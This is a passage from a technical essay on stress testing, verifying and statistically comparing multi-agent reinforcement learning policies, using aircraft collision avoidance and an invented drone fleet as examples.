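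Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that no other failure can be more probable than the most likely one, which therefore provides a bound. The bound applies to each failure path separately, so the total probability of failure can be much higher. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 others that are half as likely add up to 0.5%. The bound also fails if the search misses the most likely path, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle on a local optimum and that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario.

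### What stress testing found in aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system the FAA was developing to replace TCAS, which airliners already carried. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. In the simulations, every aircraft had the same system, and pilots obeyed its first instruction after a five-second delay. The search controlled how the pilots flew the rest of the time.

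The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Random sampling found none in such encounters with the same computing time. With three aircraft, the search found a near mid-air collision in 25 of 100 encounters.

The 18% is not a failure rate, because the search looked for the worst way each encounter could continue. That is why it is about a thousand times higher than the rate for a later version of ACAS X, which had a near mid-air collision in about one in 5,700 of nearly six million simulated encounters from the same statistical model of US air traffic.

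In several two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the instruction to climb now sent the lower aircraft towards the higher one. Most failures needed several such factors at once. Some were so contrived that the team considered them extremely unlikely in practice, such as one in which a pilot suddenly climbed hard towards an aircraft passing overhead.

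The three-aircraft tests exposed a coordination problem. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so an aircraft can receive conflicting messages from two others. Normally only one of the three receives conflicting messages, and it stays level while the others go around it. In the failures the search found, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so none gained vertical separation. The developers already knew about this rare problem and were working on it.

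Lee and colleagues also built a version of the search that runs two systems on the same seeds and rewards the learner when one fails and the other doesn't. In 2,700 encounters, it returned 28 paths on which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. With the roles reversed, it returned 39 on which only TCAS failed. One reason ACAS X failed on the 28 paths is that it alerts later to avoid unnecessary warnings, which leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The drone company could use the same approach before each software update to look for situations that the old policy handles and the new one doesn't.

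### Several rogue aircraft and several causes

Lee and colleagues' search involved at most three aircraft. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) extended adaptive stress testing to an airspace with 30 aircraft per episode. The system under test was a MARL policy that keeps aircraft apart by adjusting their speeds. All the aircraft had to stay on two crossing routes.

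The team built three searches:

- The dynamic search controls one, two or five rogue aircraft. They share one policy, trained with a method similar to MAPPO, and can speed up, slow down or hold their speed. Their reward rises as they get closer to other aircraft and reaches its maximum within 3 nautical miles.
- The static search leaves every aircraft under the system being tested and changes the permitted speed range. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks settings that the model predicts will be bad or is unsure about.
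- The hybrid search chooses the minimum speed and the number of rogue aircraft before each episode, then controls the rogue aircraft during it.

The score is the number of aircraft per episode that come into conflict with another aircraft. The dynamic search's figures are averages over 200 episodes, while the figures for the other two searches are the best result each found.

| Search | What it controls | Conflicting aircraft, search | Conflicting aircraft, random choices |
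| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic | 1 rogue aircraft | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| Dynamic | 2 rogue aircraft | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| Dynamic | 5 rogue aircraft | 5.30 | 5.20 |
| Static | minimum speed | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Static | minimum and maximum speed | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Hybrid | minimum speed and rogue aircraft | 7.00 | 4.80 |

The hybrid search found the worst episodes, which supports varying several causes together. An evaluator who tested speed limits only with well-behaved aircraft, and rogue aircraft only at the usual speed limits, would have missed those episodes. But with five rogue aircraft, trained ones caused hardly more conflicts than random ones. When half a dozen aircraft are already in trouble, random behaviour may be bad enough that a search can add little.

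In a further test, Guo and colleagues added aircraft that had lost communication and held their speed. The trained rogue aircraft caused more conflicts than rogues acting at random in 11 of 12 combinations. In nine of the 12, they also caused more conflicts between pairs of aircraft that were both following the system under test. With two rogues and two aircraft that had lost communication, for example, 0.42 aircraft per episode were in conflicts of this kind, compared with 0.19 when the rogues acted at random. A rogue aircraft can therefore cause a conflict between two aircraft that are both following the system, and a test that records only the rogue's own conflicts will miss it.

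This version omits the original method's likelihood term, so the rogue aircraft earn as much reward for a manoeuvre no pilot would attempt as for a common mistake. The results show what can make the system fail, but not which failures the operator should expect.

### Running only the cases where agents disagree

All of these searches get information about a case only by simulating it. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) proposes a filter, DisQ, that discards unpromising cases before they are simulated.

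It works with Q-learning, in which each agent estimates the return it can expect from each action. If all agents share one reward, their estimates for their best actions should roughly agree. DisQ adds up the differences between every pair of agents in the starting state s:

D(s) = sum over pairs i, j of | max Qᵢ − max Qⱼ |

where max Qᵢ is agent i's estimate for its best action. If three invented drones expect returns of 600, 590 and 520, the differences are 10, 80 and 70, so D is 160. The evaluator calculates D for 25 ordinary episodes, sets a threshold that about 10% of starting states exceed, and simulates only those states.

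The filter needs something to generate the cases. Gross and colleagues tried random generation and a genetic algorithm, which combines and slightly changes the starting positions that gave the lowest rewards. One test was Speaker Listener, in which one agent can talk but not move and has to guide another to the right landmark. With decentralised training, where each agent has its own network, the results were:

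| Method | Episodes run | Failures | Share that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Random with DisQ | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic with DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

The filter roughly doubled the share of failures with either generator. The genetic algorithm without the filter still found the most failures in total, so DisQ is mainly useful when each simulation takes a lot of time or compute.

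Gross and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if its reward was in the lowest 5% for random testing, whether or not a safety event occurred. Random testing therefore has a 5% failure rate by definition. They checked how well low reward matches collisions in Simple Spread, a task in which agents spread out to cover landmarks. With two agents and decentralised training, 47.6% of the low-reward episodes included a collision, but so did 21.7% of the rest. Since the rest make up about 95% of all episodes, roughly nine in ten episodes with a collision counted as passes. The drone company would need to replace the reward threshold with near misses, which the method allows, and then check whether disagreement still predicts them.

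DisQ also failed in several tests. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, it made no practical difference, and 63–85% of failures never showed a large disagreement. In Simple Spread, with three agents sharing one network, random cases that passed the filter failed less often than unfiltered ones (3.4% against 5%). Filtering the genetic algorithm's cases in the same setup cut the share that failed from 20.7% to 5.9%. The filter was also unreliable for partly trained policies, whose estimates are still poor.

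In Simple Spread with two agents and separate networks, only 22% of miscoordinated episodes showed a large disagreement at the start, while another 60% developed one later. Monitoring disagreement throughout the episode could catch more of these failures, but when agents shared one network, disagreement was about as common in successful episodes as in failures. The invented drones share a network, so this monitoring looks unpromising for them.

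The method can't test most MAPPO policies because a shared critic provides no separate estimates to compare. In VDN and QMIX, the agents' scores need not match, since each is only part of a team value.

### Many failures or many kinds of failure

A search rewarded for every failure may keep returning to the first weakness it finds. Several methods therefore also reward variety, using measures like those described earlier for scenarios.

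MASTest, a 2024 method for multi-agent systems, searches for varied behavior both in individual agents and in the team as a whole. Gross and colleagues describe it as changing agents' actions, simplifying the resulting states and trajectories to compare them, and considering how severe and frequent the failures are. MASTest must run each episode before it can determine whether the case was new, so it takes more computation than DisQ but can respond to what happens later in the episode.

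*DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) divides the space of possible scenarios into a grid and records how many tests have been run in each cell and how many failed. While it is finding plenty of failures, it makes small changes to scenarios where these have a large effect. When failures become scarce, it moves to untested cells, especially those next to cells with many failures.

Only one of the five systems used to test DiCriTest was multi-agent, a navigation task for cooperating agents. On that task, DiCriTest found 114% more critical scenarios than random testing and 31% more than MDPFuzz, a well-known alternative. But random testing covered more of the grid, reaching 783 cells compared with 645 for DiCriTest and 473 for MDPFuzz. Chu and colleagues count a scenario as critical if the agents fail the task or run out of attempts, so these totals include cases in which nobody was in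 danger.

MDPFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that generates many test inputs, often by altering earlier ones, to make software fail. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing, giving each 12 hours. All the tests were single-agent, so the study excluded MASTest. The table shows two of the three tasks, a two-legged walking robot and a car in CARLA. A crash means the robot fell, or the car hit something or failed to arrive in time. "Kinds" is the number of groups of crashes with similar movements, averaged over five runs.

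| Method | Robot crashes | Kinds | Car crashes | Kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in both tasks, but its 291 car crashes fell into only two groups. G-Model found about a third fewer, in five times as many groups. Random testing beat four of the five fuzzers on the robot, largely because no time goes to choosing the next test. It did worse on the car, where there are far more possible scenarios.

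Each fuzzer also found crashes from almost entirely different starting scenarios than the others did, so running two dissimilar fuzzers is probably better than running one for twice as long. It is not known whether the ranking holds for teams of agents. A drone company should include random testing when it compares fuzzers, since a computationally intensive search that can't beat random testing isn't worth using.

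### Opponents trained to beat a frozen policy

Search has found striking failures in KataGo, a Go program that learned through self-play and plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a second program only to beat it. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Though not a strong player in general, it could lead KataGo into serious blunders. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

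Defending against such opponents has proved difficult. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new opponents, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new opponent trained against the defended program.

This is strong evidence that a system can perform very well on average, even against very strong opponents, and still have a weakness that almost any determined opponent can exploit. Cooperative drones may be more vulnerable than KataGo was, because KataGo trained against an opponent that was trying to win, while the drones in the invented example have encountered only partners that were trying to avoid them.

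Most pilots want to stay away from a drone, whereas a Go opponent tries only to win and may make any legal move. When the drone company trains adversarial aircraft to look for accidents, it should therefore penalise unlikely behaviour, as in adaptive stress testing. It needs to restrict simulated attackers only to what a real attacker could physically do. After each repair, the company should train new opponents from scratch, because replaying the old attack tests only whether the policy has learned to stop that attack.

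### Proving that a model has no failures

Model checking examines every possible course of events in a mathematical model instead of sampling some of them. The evaluator lists a finite set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. With the joint policy frozen, the agents' actions are fixed in each state, so only chance determines which state comes next. Software can then calculate the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

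Suppose two invented drones approach a crossing, and the policy lets one go first once a radio message has settled the order. At each step, the message has a 70% chance of arriving, after which they cross safely. It has a 20% chance of being late, so both hold and try again. There is also a 10% chance that it is lost and both enter the crossing, which leads to a near miss 5% of the time. If p is the probability of an eventual near miss, then

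p = 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × p + 0.1 × 0.05

which gives p = 0.00625, or one near miss in 160 crossings. The calculation covers every possible number of late messages, including long delays that a simulation might never produce. If p had been 0, that would have proved that this policy never causes a near miss in this model.

The proof covers only the model. If real drones lose 20% of messages and the model assumes a different rate, the answer is wrong. The model also has to group continuous quantities such as position and wind into coarse categories, and a small error within one category can decide whether two drones touch. If a policy has memory, that memory becomes part of the state, which complicates the model further.

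Model checking works for teams as well as single agents. Gross and colleagues mention COOL-MC, a tool that trains single-agent and multi-agent policies in a modelled environment and can verify them at any stage of training. The obstacle is size. Take the 1,000 coarse situations per drone used earlier, treat identical drones as interchangeable, and store one eight-byte number per state:

| Drones | Joint states | Memory |
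| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 500,000 | 4 megabytes |
| 3 | about 170 million | 1.3 gigabytes |
| 4 | about 42 billion | 335 gigabytes |
| 10 | about 3 × 10²³ | about 2 trillion terabytes |

The actual requirement can be lower because the software can skip states the frozen policy never reaches, but it won't be low enough for ten drones in realistic traffic. Lee and colleagues note that people who verify collision-avoidance systems often simplify the model or check only part of the system.

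Automated theorem proving derives a safety property from mathematical rules without listing every state. But if the software finds no proof, the evaluator doesn't know whether the system is unsafe or the proof was too hard to find.

A sensible compromise for the drone company is to check crossings of two or three drones exhaustively and use search for the whole fleet. The company can also use the exhaustive check to test the search. If the search fails to find a near miss that the exhaustive check found with three drones, the company has little reason to trust the search with ten.

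### Reproducing, grouping and repairing failures

When a search reports a failure, the evaluator should first replay it. This requires the seeds, the starting state and the exact versions of the policy, filter and simulator. If the same inputs give a different result, the simulator has a source of variation that the evaluator doesn't control and needs to find before trusting other results.

The next check is whether the drones could have avoided the failure. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completed the same task. This excludes impossible scenarios, such as one where a drone starts a metre from a wall at full speed. It also excludes real weaknesses that both policies share, so the evaluator should look at a sample of the discarded cases.

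A failure scenario found by search usually includes disturbances that did not contribute to the failure. The evaluator can identify them by replaying the scenario with one disturbance removed at a time. Suppose two drones have a near miss during a gust of wind and a radio fault. If the near miss still happens without the gust but not without the radio fault, the gust was irrelevant. Sometimes removing any one of several disturbances prevents the failure, and then all of them belong in the description of the cause.

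This makes it easier to group failures by cause. Lee and colleagues sorted theirs by hand. Kang and colleagues used software to group the walking robot's falls by its movements, then examined examples from two groups. In one, the robot was unsteady at low speed and fell forwards, and in the other it lost its posture and fell backwards.

Any repair can make something else worse, whether the company retrains the policy or changes the safety filter. Lee and colleagues point out that making ACAS X intervene earlier would prevent some of the sudden-climb failures but also cause more unnecessary alerts.

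Retraining a policy on the failures can make it worse. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot separately on each method's crashes, then ran all six methods again. After the robot was retrained on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes than before, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more and random testing 15.1% more. Only retraining on the crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which had found the fewest, reduced the number of crashes that all six methods found, in one case by just 2%.

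That repair also introduced new failures. On 1,000 random test scenarios, the robot failed 16 times both before and after retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes. But about 14 of the later failures were in scenarios it had previously passed, a change that the total failure rate doesn't show.

After a policy is repaired, the evaluator should replay the old failures, rerun scenarios that the old policy passed, and search for failures again with a method that was not used in the repair. A retrained policy also needs a new estimate of its failure rate.

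Developers can also use the failures to train a monitor that warns of new ones. On the walking robot, Kang and colleagues' monitors usually classified more than 95% of cases correctly, including crashes found by methods absent from their training. But the team gave the monitors the last 25 steps before each crash, when the robot may already have been falling, and 30% of the cases were crashes. If only one flight in 1,000 leads to a failure, even a false alarm rate of 0.24% produces more than two false alarms for every real warning.

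### Why finding no failures is not a failure rate

Suppose the drone company runs 100,000 stress-test episodes and finds no near miss. It can't report a near-miss rate below one in 100,000, because the search didn't choose situations in proportion to how often they occur in service. The search may have used 90,000 episodes on one crossing where the drones looked vulnerable but were safe, and never tested a radio failure near the landing pads.

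A search can find no failures for at least three reasons: there are none to find, it stopped too soon, or it got stuck in the wrong place. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell which reason applied to the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which their search found nothing.

When a search finds no failures, the evaluator can learn how much that result means by testing the search on planted defects. For example, the evaluator could make 20 copies of the drone software, each with a different known defect, such as a filter that ignores the third-nearest aircraft. If the search finds 18 of the 20 defects within its usual budget, finding nothing in the real software is fairly good evidence that it has no similar defect. If the search finds only five, finding nothing is little evidence of that. This test measures only how well the search finds defects like the planted ones, and a real defect may be unlike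 any of them.

Finding many failures doesn't give a failure rate either, as the 18% for ACAS X showed. To estimate the rate, the evaluator has to draw test hours in their natural proportions or apply a correction such as importance sampling.

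## Comparing training methods statistically

The drone company has to choose a training method before it spends thousands of test hours on one frozen policy. It will rely on that method again after each software update, because every retraining produces a new policy. When the company compares methods, it therefore has to predict what each one would produce if run again.

### Where the variation comes from

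Training runs, tasks and evaluation episodes all add variation to a comparison. Runs differ because the initial weights and the exploration during training are random. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Perez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2026) notes that practitioners often struggle to compare MARL runs for this reason. Tasks differ in difficulty, and a method can do well on some and badly on others. Episodes differ even for one frozen policy on one task, because wind, traffic and parcels change from hour to hour.

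For a single task, the typical error in a method's average return is

standard error = √(σ²_run / R + σ²_episode / (R × E))

where R is the number of training runs, E is the number of test episodes per run, and the two σ's are the standard deviations between runs and between episodes. Suppose the drones' hourly return has a standard deviation of 80 points, as before, and the policies' true averages vary by 20 points from run to run. With five runs and 32 episodes each, the standard error is 11.0 points. Ten times as many episodes would reduce it only to 9.2. Doubling the number of runs would reduce it to 7.7, with a fifth as many test episodes.

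The formula doesn't account for the choice of tasks. More runs on the same tasks can't show how a method would perform on others, and a different selection of tasks can change which method performs best, as the SMAC maps showed.

### What published papers report

Gorsane and colleagues audited 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty, so readers can't tell whether a method won by luck. Many papers also didn't report how often policies were evaluated or how many episodes were used.

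Scores for the same method varied widely between papers. On the SMAC map MMM2, different game versions and training lengths explained part of the variation in QMIX's published win rates, but differences remained after accounting for these and every other detail the papers gave. Copying a rival method's score from an earlier paper is therefore a poor substitute for running it again.

*How Much Can Change In A Year?*, a follow-up from December 2023, added newer papers to the same database and found that many of the problems remained, including unreported uncertainty and missing evaluation details.

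Practice in papers since then has been mixed. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 methods with five runs each and reported 75% confidence intervals. A 95% interval from five runs would be about twice as wide. GRASP (2026) used three runs, while *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) used 25 and started all its methods from the same 25 sets of initial weights, which removes one source of chance from the comparison. Conference checklists now include questions about error bars, so omitting uncertainty altogether is probably harder. But a paper can satisfy them with very few runs. *RL-IF* (2026), a reinforcement learning study, reports standard errors from "at least 3 random seeds".

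### A standard protocol

Gorsane and colleagues proposed a default procedure for cooperative MARL:

1. Train each method ten times on each task. Use 2 million steps for methods that reuse old experience, and 20 million for those that learn only from their current policy.
2. Every 10,000 steps, test the current joint policy for 32 episodes.
3. Take the best joint policy found during training and test it for another 320 episodes.
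4. Rescale the returns on each task so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
5. Combine the tasks using the interquartile mean with a 95% stratified bootstrap interval, and add the optimality gap, the probability of improvement and performance profiles.

The 320 extra episodes matter because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. A 2-million-step run has 200 tests of 32 episodes each. If the policy's true win rate were 80% throughout, its best test would typically show 31 wins out of 32, or 97%. Testing the chosen policy on 320 new episodes would give an estimate of about 80%.

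The statistics in the last step come from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five single-agent methods 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples to imitate published comparisons. The usual summary, the median across games, was so noisy that confirming a 10% improvement took about 100 runs. The mean can be dominated by a few games with huge scores. The interquartile mean is a compromise that averages only the middle half of the scores.

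### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap, step by step

Suppose the drone company trains four policies with each of two methods for its eastern sector, and another four for its western sector. These are invented scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1:

| Method and sector | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, east | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| A, west | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
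| B, east | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| B, west | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

To calculate method A's interquartile mean, the evaluator sorts its eight scores and drops the lowest two (0.10 and 0.20) and the highest two (0.86 and 0.90). The other four average

(0.76 + 0.78 + 0.80 + 0.84) / 4 = 0.795

Method B's interquartile mean is 0.72.

A bootstrap estimates how much such a figure might change with new training runs. In a stratified bootstrap, the evaluator resamples each task separately. For method A, the software draws four eastern scores at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and then does the same for the west. One resample might contain 0.90, 0.84, 0.20 and 0.20 from the east, and 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.10 from the west. Its interquartile mean is 0.635. The software repeats this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

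This example is small enough to work out all 65,536 possible draws, which give an interval of 0.345 to 0.83 for method A and 0.70 to 0.74 for method B. These intervals apply to new runs in the same two sectors, because the bootstrap never draws a new sector. If each policy had flown in both sectors, the evaluator would need to draw each policy's two scores together, because a weak policy may do badly in both.

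The probability of improvement is the chance that a randomly chosen run of one method beats a randomly chosen run of the other on the same task. Method A wins 12 of the 16 possible pairings in each sector, so its probability of improvement is 75%. This measure ignores the size of each win or loss.

A performance profile shows, for each possible score, the share of runs that score above it. All of method B's runs score above 0.5, compared with 75% of method A's. Half of method A's runs score above 0.79, and none of method B's do.

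The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target, with no credit for exceeding it. For a target of 0.7, it is 0.14 for method A and 0.01 for method B.

### What to add for safety

The interquartile mean ranks method A first, even though a quarter of its policies barely work. The ordinary mean ranks B first, at 0.72 to A's 0.655. A's interquartile mean would still be 0.795 if both of its failed runs had scored 0.75. A's bootstrap interval is 12 times as wide as B's, which is a warning sign, but a reader who looks only at the interquartile mean will miss it.

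Ignoring outliers is reasonable when researchers want to know how well a method usually works and can do only a few runs, but it is a bad way to look for dangerous policies. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that anyone who wants reliable methods needs a measure that includes the lower tail, which is partly why they use the ordinary mean.

The company should also compare safety events directly instead of inferring them from return. Here are invented near-miss rates per 1,000 hours for 12 training runs of each method, where the limit is one:

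| Measure | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 12 policies | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 6, 12 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Mean | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| Average of the worst quarter | 6.1 | 0.77 |
| Worst run | 12 | 0.8 |
| Runs over the limit | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The last three rows show the problem that the interquartile mean hides. The worst run is easy to understand, but it tends to get worse as the evaluator adds runs, so it can only be compared between methods with the same number of runs. The average of the worst quarter of runs is steadier. The share of runs over the limit is the most direct answer to the company's question, because it estimates the chance that the next retraining will produce an unacceptable policy.

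The share of training runs that produce a dangerous policy needs a confidence interval too. If a tenth of all runs produce one, ten runs have a 35% chance of including none, and three runs have a 73% chance. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives such intervals for 50 training runs. When none of the 50 reached a certain stage of the task, the 95% interval for the chance that a new run would reach it still extended to 7.1%.

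Since the company will deploy only one policy, it could use method A and discard the two bad policies, provided its tests reliably identify them. The other ten are safer than any of method B's. But a bad policy may fail only in situations the tests miss, and the company will face the same risk after every retraining.

An average can also be a score that hardly any run gets. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) trained a standard single-agent method 250 times to balance a pole on a cart. About 70% of the runs scored around 20 and the rest around 250, so the mean was near 90. One learning rate gave the highest average, a smaller one gave the best successful runs, and a larger one gave the least bad failures. A company that tunes its drones for average return may therefore choose settings that make catastrophic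 training failures more likely.

### How choosing the best policy hides failures

Scoring the best policy found during training, as the protocol does, can also hide a later decline. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) gives an example on the SMAC map 8m, where a variant of QMIX was ahead of simple imitation halfway through training, then deteriorated and finished behind. Scoring the best policy may be acceptable if the company can recognise and save that version, but the evaluator should also report the final policy's score.

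Taking the maximum can also reverse a comparison. Agarwal and colleagues found that the Atari method CURL appeared to beat another method, DER, because CURL's scoring procedure involved a maximum. When they scored DER the same way, its result was far higher than CURL's published one.

Researchers sometimes leave failed runs out of their results. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters and Liu (2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating AI agents and found that none reported, alongside the main scores, how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped. The drone company should publish the number of training runs it started and explain each one it left out. If it picks a configuration from a large search, it can retrain that configuration with new seeds and report the mean of the new runs instead of the best original run, as *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026)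 does.

### Fair baselines

A new method can also outperform its competitors because they were badly implemented or poorly tuned. Formanek and colleagues examined five papers from leading venues on offline MARL, where agents learn from a fixed set of recorded experience instead of practising in a simulator. All five compared their method with a multi-agent version of conservative Q-learning, but the versions differed markedly, and the papers often gave few details and no code. No SMAC map appeared in all five papers.

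The team then wrote four simple baselines, including one that just imitates the recorded actions. It trained them on the original papers' datasets, with ten seeds and the same settings for all tasks in an environment. The baselines matched or beat the best published result on 35 of 47 datasets.

This is strong evidence that those papers overstated their progress, but it describes the field as it was in 2024. The team copied the competing scores from the papers and counted a result as a match if a statistical test found no significant difference. One side had five runs, so some of those matches could hide real differences. Several datasets were unavailable, so the comparison leaves out part of the earlier work.

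Papadopoulos and colleagues found a similar pattern when they benchmarked methods that learn by practising. Three newer methods (EOI, EMC and MASER) had done well on SMAC or a football simulator but did worse than standard ones on most of the fully cooperative tasks. The team mostly used the settings suggested in the original papers, so more tuning might have narrowed the gap, although they found no significant differences in preliminary tests.

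Tuning can change how methods rank. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe reinforcement learning methods on simulated robots. On a task in which a robot pushes a block past hazards, three of the methods scored between 25 and 34, behind a fourth, FOCOPS. Lowering one setting, which limits how much each update can change the policy, raised all three to about 81 and put them ahead of FOCOPS. A fair comparison therefore gives every method the same tuning budget. The drone company should give its rule-based controller that budget too, since engineers can also tune it.

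### How many training runs are enough

CRAX runs fast enough on a graphics processor to measure directly how much extra training runs help. Tomilin and colleagues trained the seven methods and an ordinary one 20 times on each of eight tasks. They then calculated the 95% confidence interval for smaller numbers of runs, as a percentage of the mean:

| Training runs | Average interval |
| --- | --- |
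| 2 | ±90% |
| 3 | ±40% |
| 5 | ±22% |
| 20 | only slightly narrower on most tasks, still about ±30% on the hardest |

Results on the hardest tasks stay uncertain because training occasionally fails to produce a useful policy. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to give similar results. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that a method is consistent. These tasks all have a single agent, and a MARL team may need more runs because it can also settle on different conventions in different runs.

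The number of runs also depends on the size of the difference. A standard formula gives the number needed per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level:

R ≈ 15.7 × σ²_run / Δ²

Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the number of runs you need. For a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. If the drone policies' average returns have a standard deviation of 20 points between runs, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 63 runs per method.

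Comparing methods on rare training failures takes even more training runs. To distinguish a method that produces a dangerous policy in 10% of runs from one that does so in 2%, the company would need about 140 runs of each, even if its tests identified every dangerous policy.

Tuning on a few runs adds another source of error. Patterson and colleagues ran four methods 250 times with every combination of settings on six small control tasks, which gave them a reliable ranking. They then simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs to tune and compare the methods, and counted how often the ranking came out wrong:

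| Runs per simulated paper | CliffWorld | Acrobot | MountainCar | PuddleWorld | LunarLander | Cartpole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 54% | 47% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 19% | 31% | 9% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| 30 | 14% | 22% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The protocol's ten runs would have been plenty for Cartpole but would have given the wrong ranking for Acrobot almost a third of the time.

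### Whether benchmarks can rank methods at all

Jordan and colleagues doubt that most researchers can do enough runs to rank methods reliably. They ran eight standard methods about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic single-agent tasks and treated the results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 smaller datasets at each of several sizes and tried to recover the ranking. With 100 runs per method and task, the 95% intervals were still about 0.15 wide on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Identifying the best method could take hundreds or thousands of runs, because no method was best on every task.

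Jordan and colleagues also advise against trusting bootstrap intervals based on fewer than 100 runs per method and task, although Agarwal and colleagues had found that these intervals worked well with ten. Agarwal and colleagues checked intervals for one method's median and interquartile mean, whereas Jordan and colleagues used ordinary means, which include the tails, and required the intervals for all eight methods to be right at once. The interquartile mean needs fewer runs partly because it leaves out rare failures, so ten runs may be enough to estimate typical performance but far too few to estimate safety.

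Jordan and colleagues would prefer more experiments that explain why a method works. Among 144 empirical papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 91% compared performance on benchmarks and only 35% included an explanatory experiment. As an example, they tested whether exploration techniques improve a policy everywhere or only in the situations it visits often. In a small maze, starting episodes from rarely visited places improved the policy over more of the maze. A similar result for the drones would be relevant to safety, because accidents tend to happen in situations that are rare in training.

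A result from an explanatory experiment in a small maze may not hold for ten drones over a city, so Jordan and colleagues still want benchmarks to check that an idea works outside a carefully controlled experiment. Patterson and colleagues propose a way to run benchmarks with less computation. They use a few runs to find one group of settings that works across all the tasks, then use most of the computing time to retrain with those settings, for example 100 times per task. This also exposes methods that need separate tuning for each task. One such method looked reliable when they tuned it separately for each of six tasks, but with shared settings it did worse than random actions on two of them.

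Constant reuse of a benchmark may also do less harm than critics fear. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites studies that found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. Those studies concern machine learning in general, though. Low overfitting also would not fix a benchmark like SMAC, where agents can win without observing anything.

Benchmarks are most useful when the differences between methods are large. In one food-gathering task that Papadopoulos and colleagues used, a standard method scored 0.78 and QMIX scored 0.01, with little variation between runs, so choosing between them takes far fewer than 1,000 runs. If two methods are so close that separating them would take 1,000 runs, the company loses little average return by picking either. They may still differ in how often they produce a dangerous policy, so the company should use its remaining runs to measure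 that, with its own scenarios and near-miss definition.

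## Estimating how often a trained system fails

Once the drone company has chosen a training method and frozen one policy, it needs to know how often that policy fails. The evaluator runs the policy for many hours, with each condition appearing as often as it would in real use, and counts the near misses.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose the fleet completes n one-hour episodes without a near miss. If every episode has the same probability p of containing one, and the episodes are independent, the probability of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

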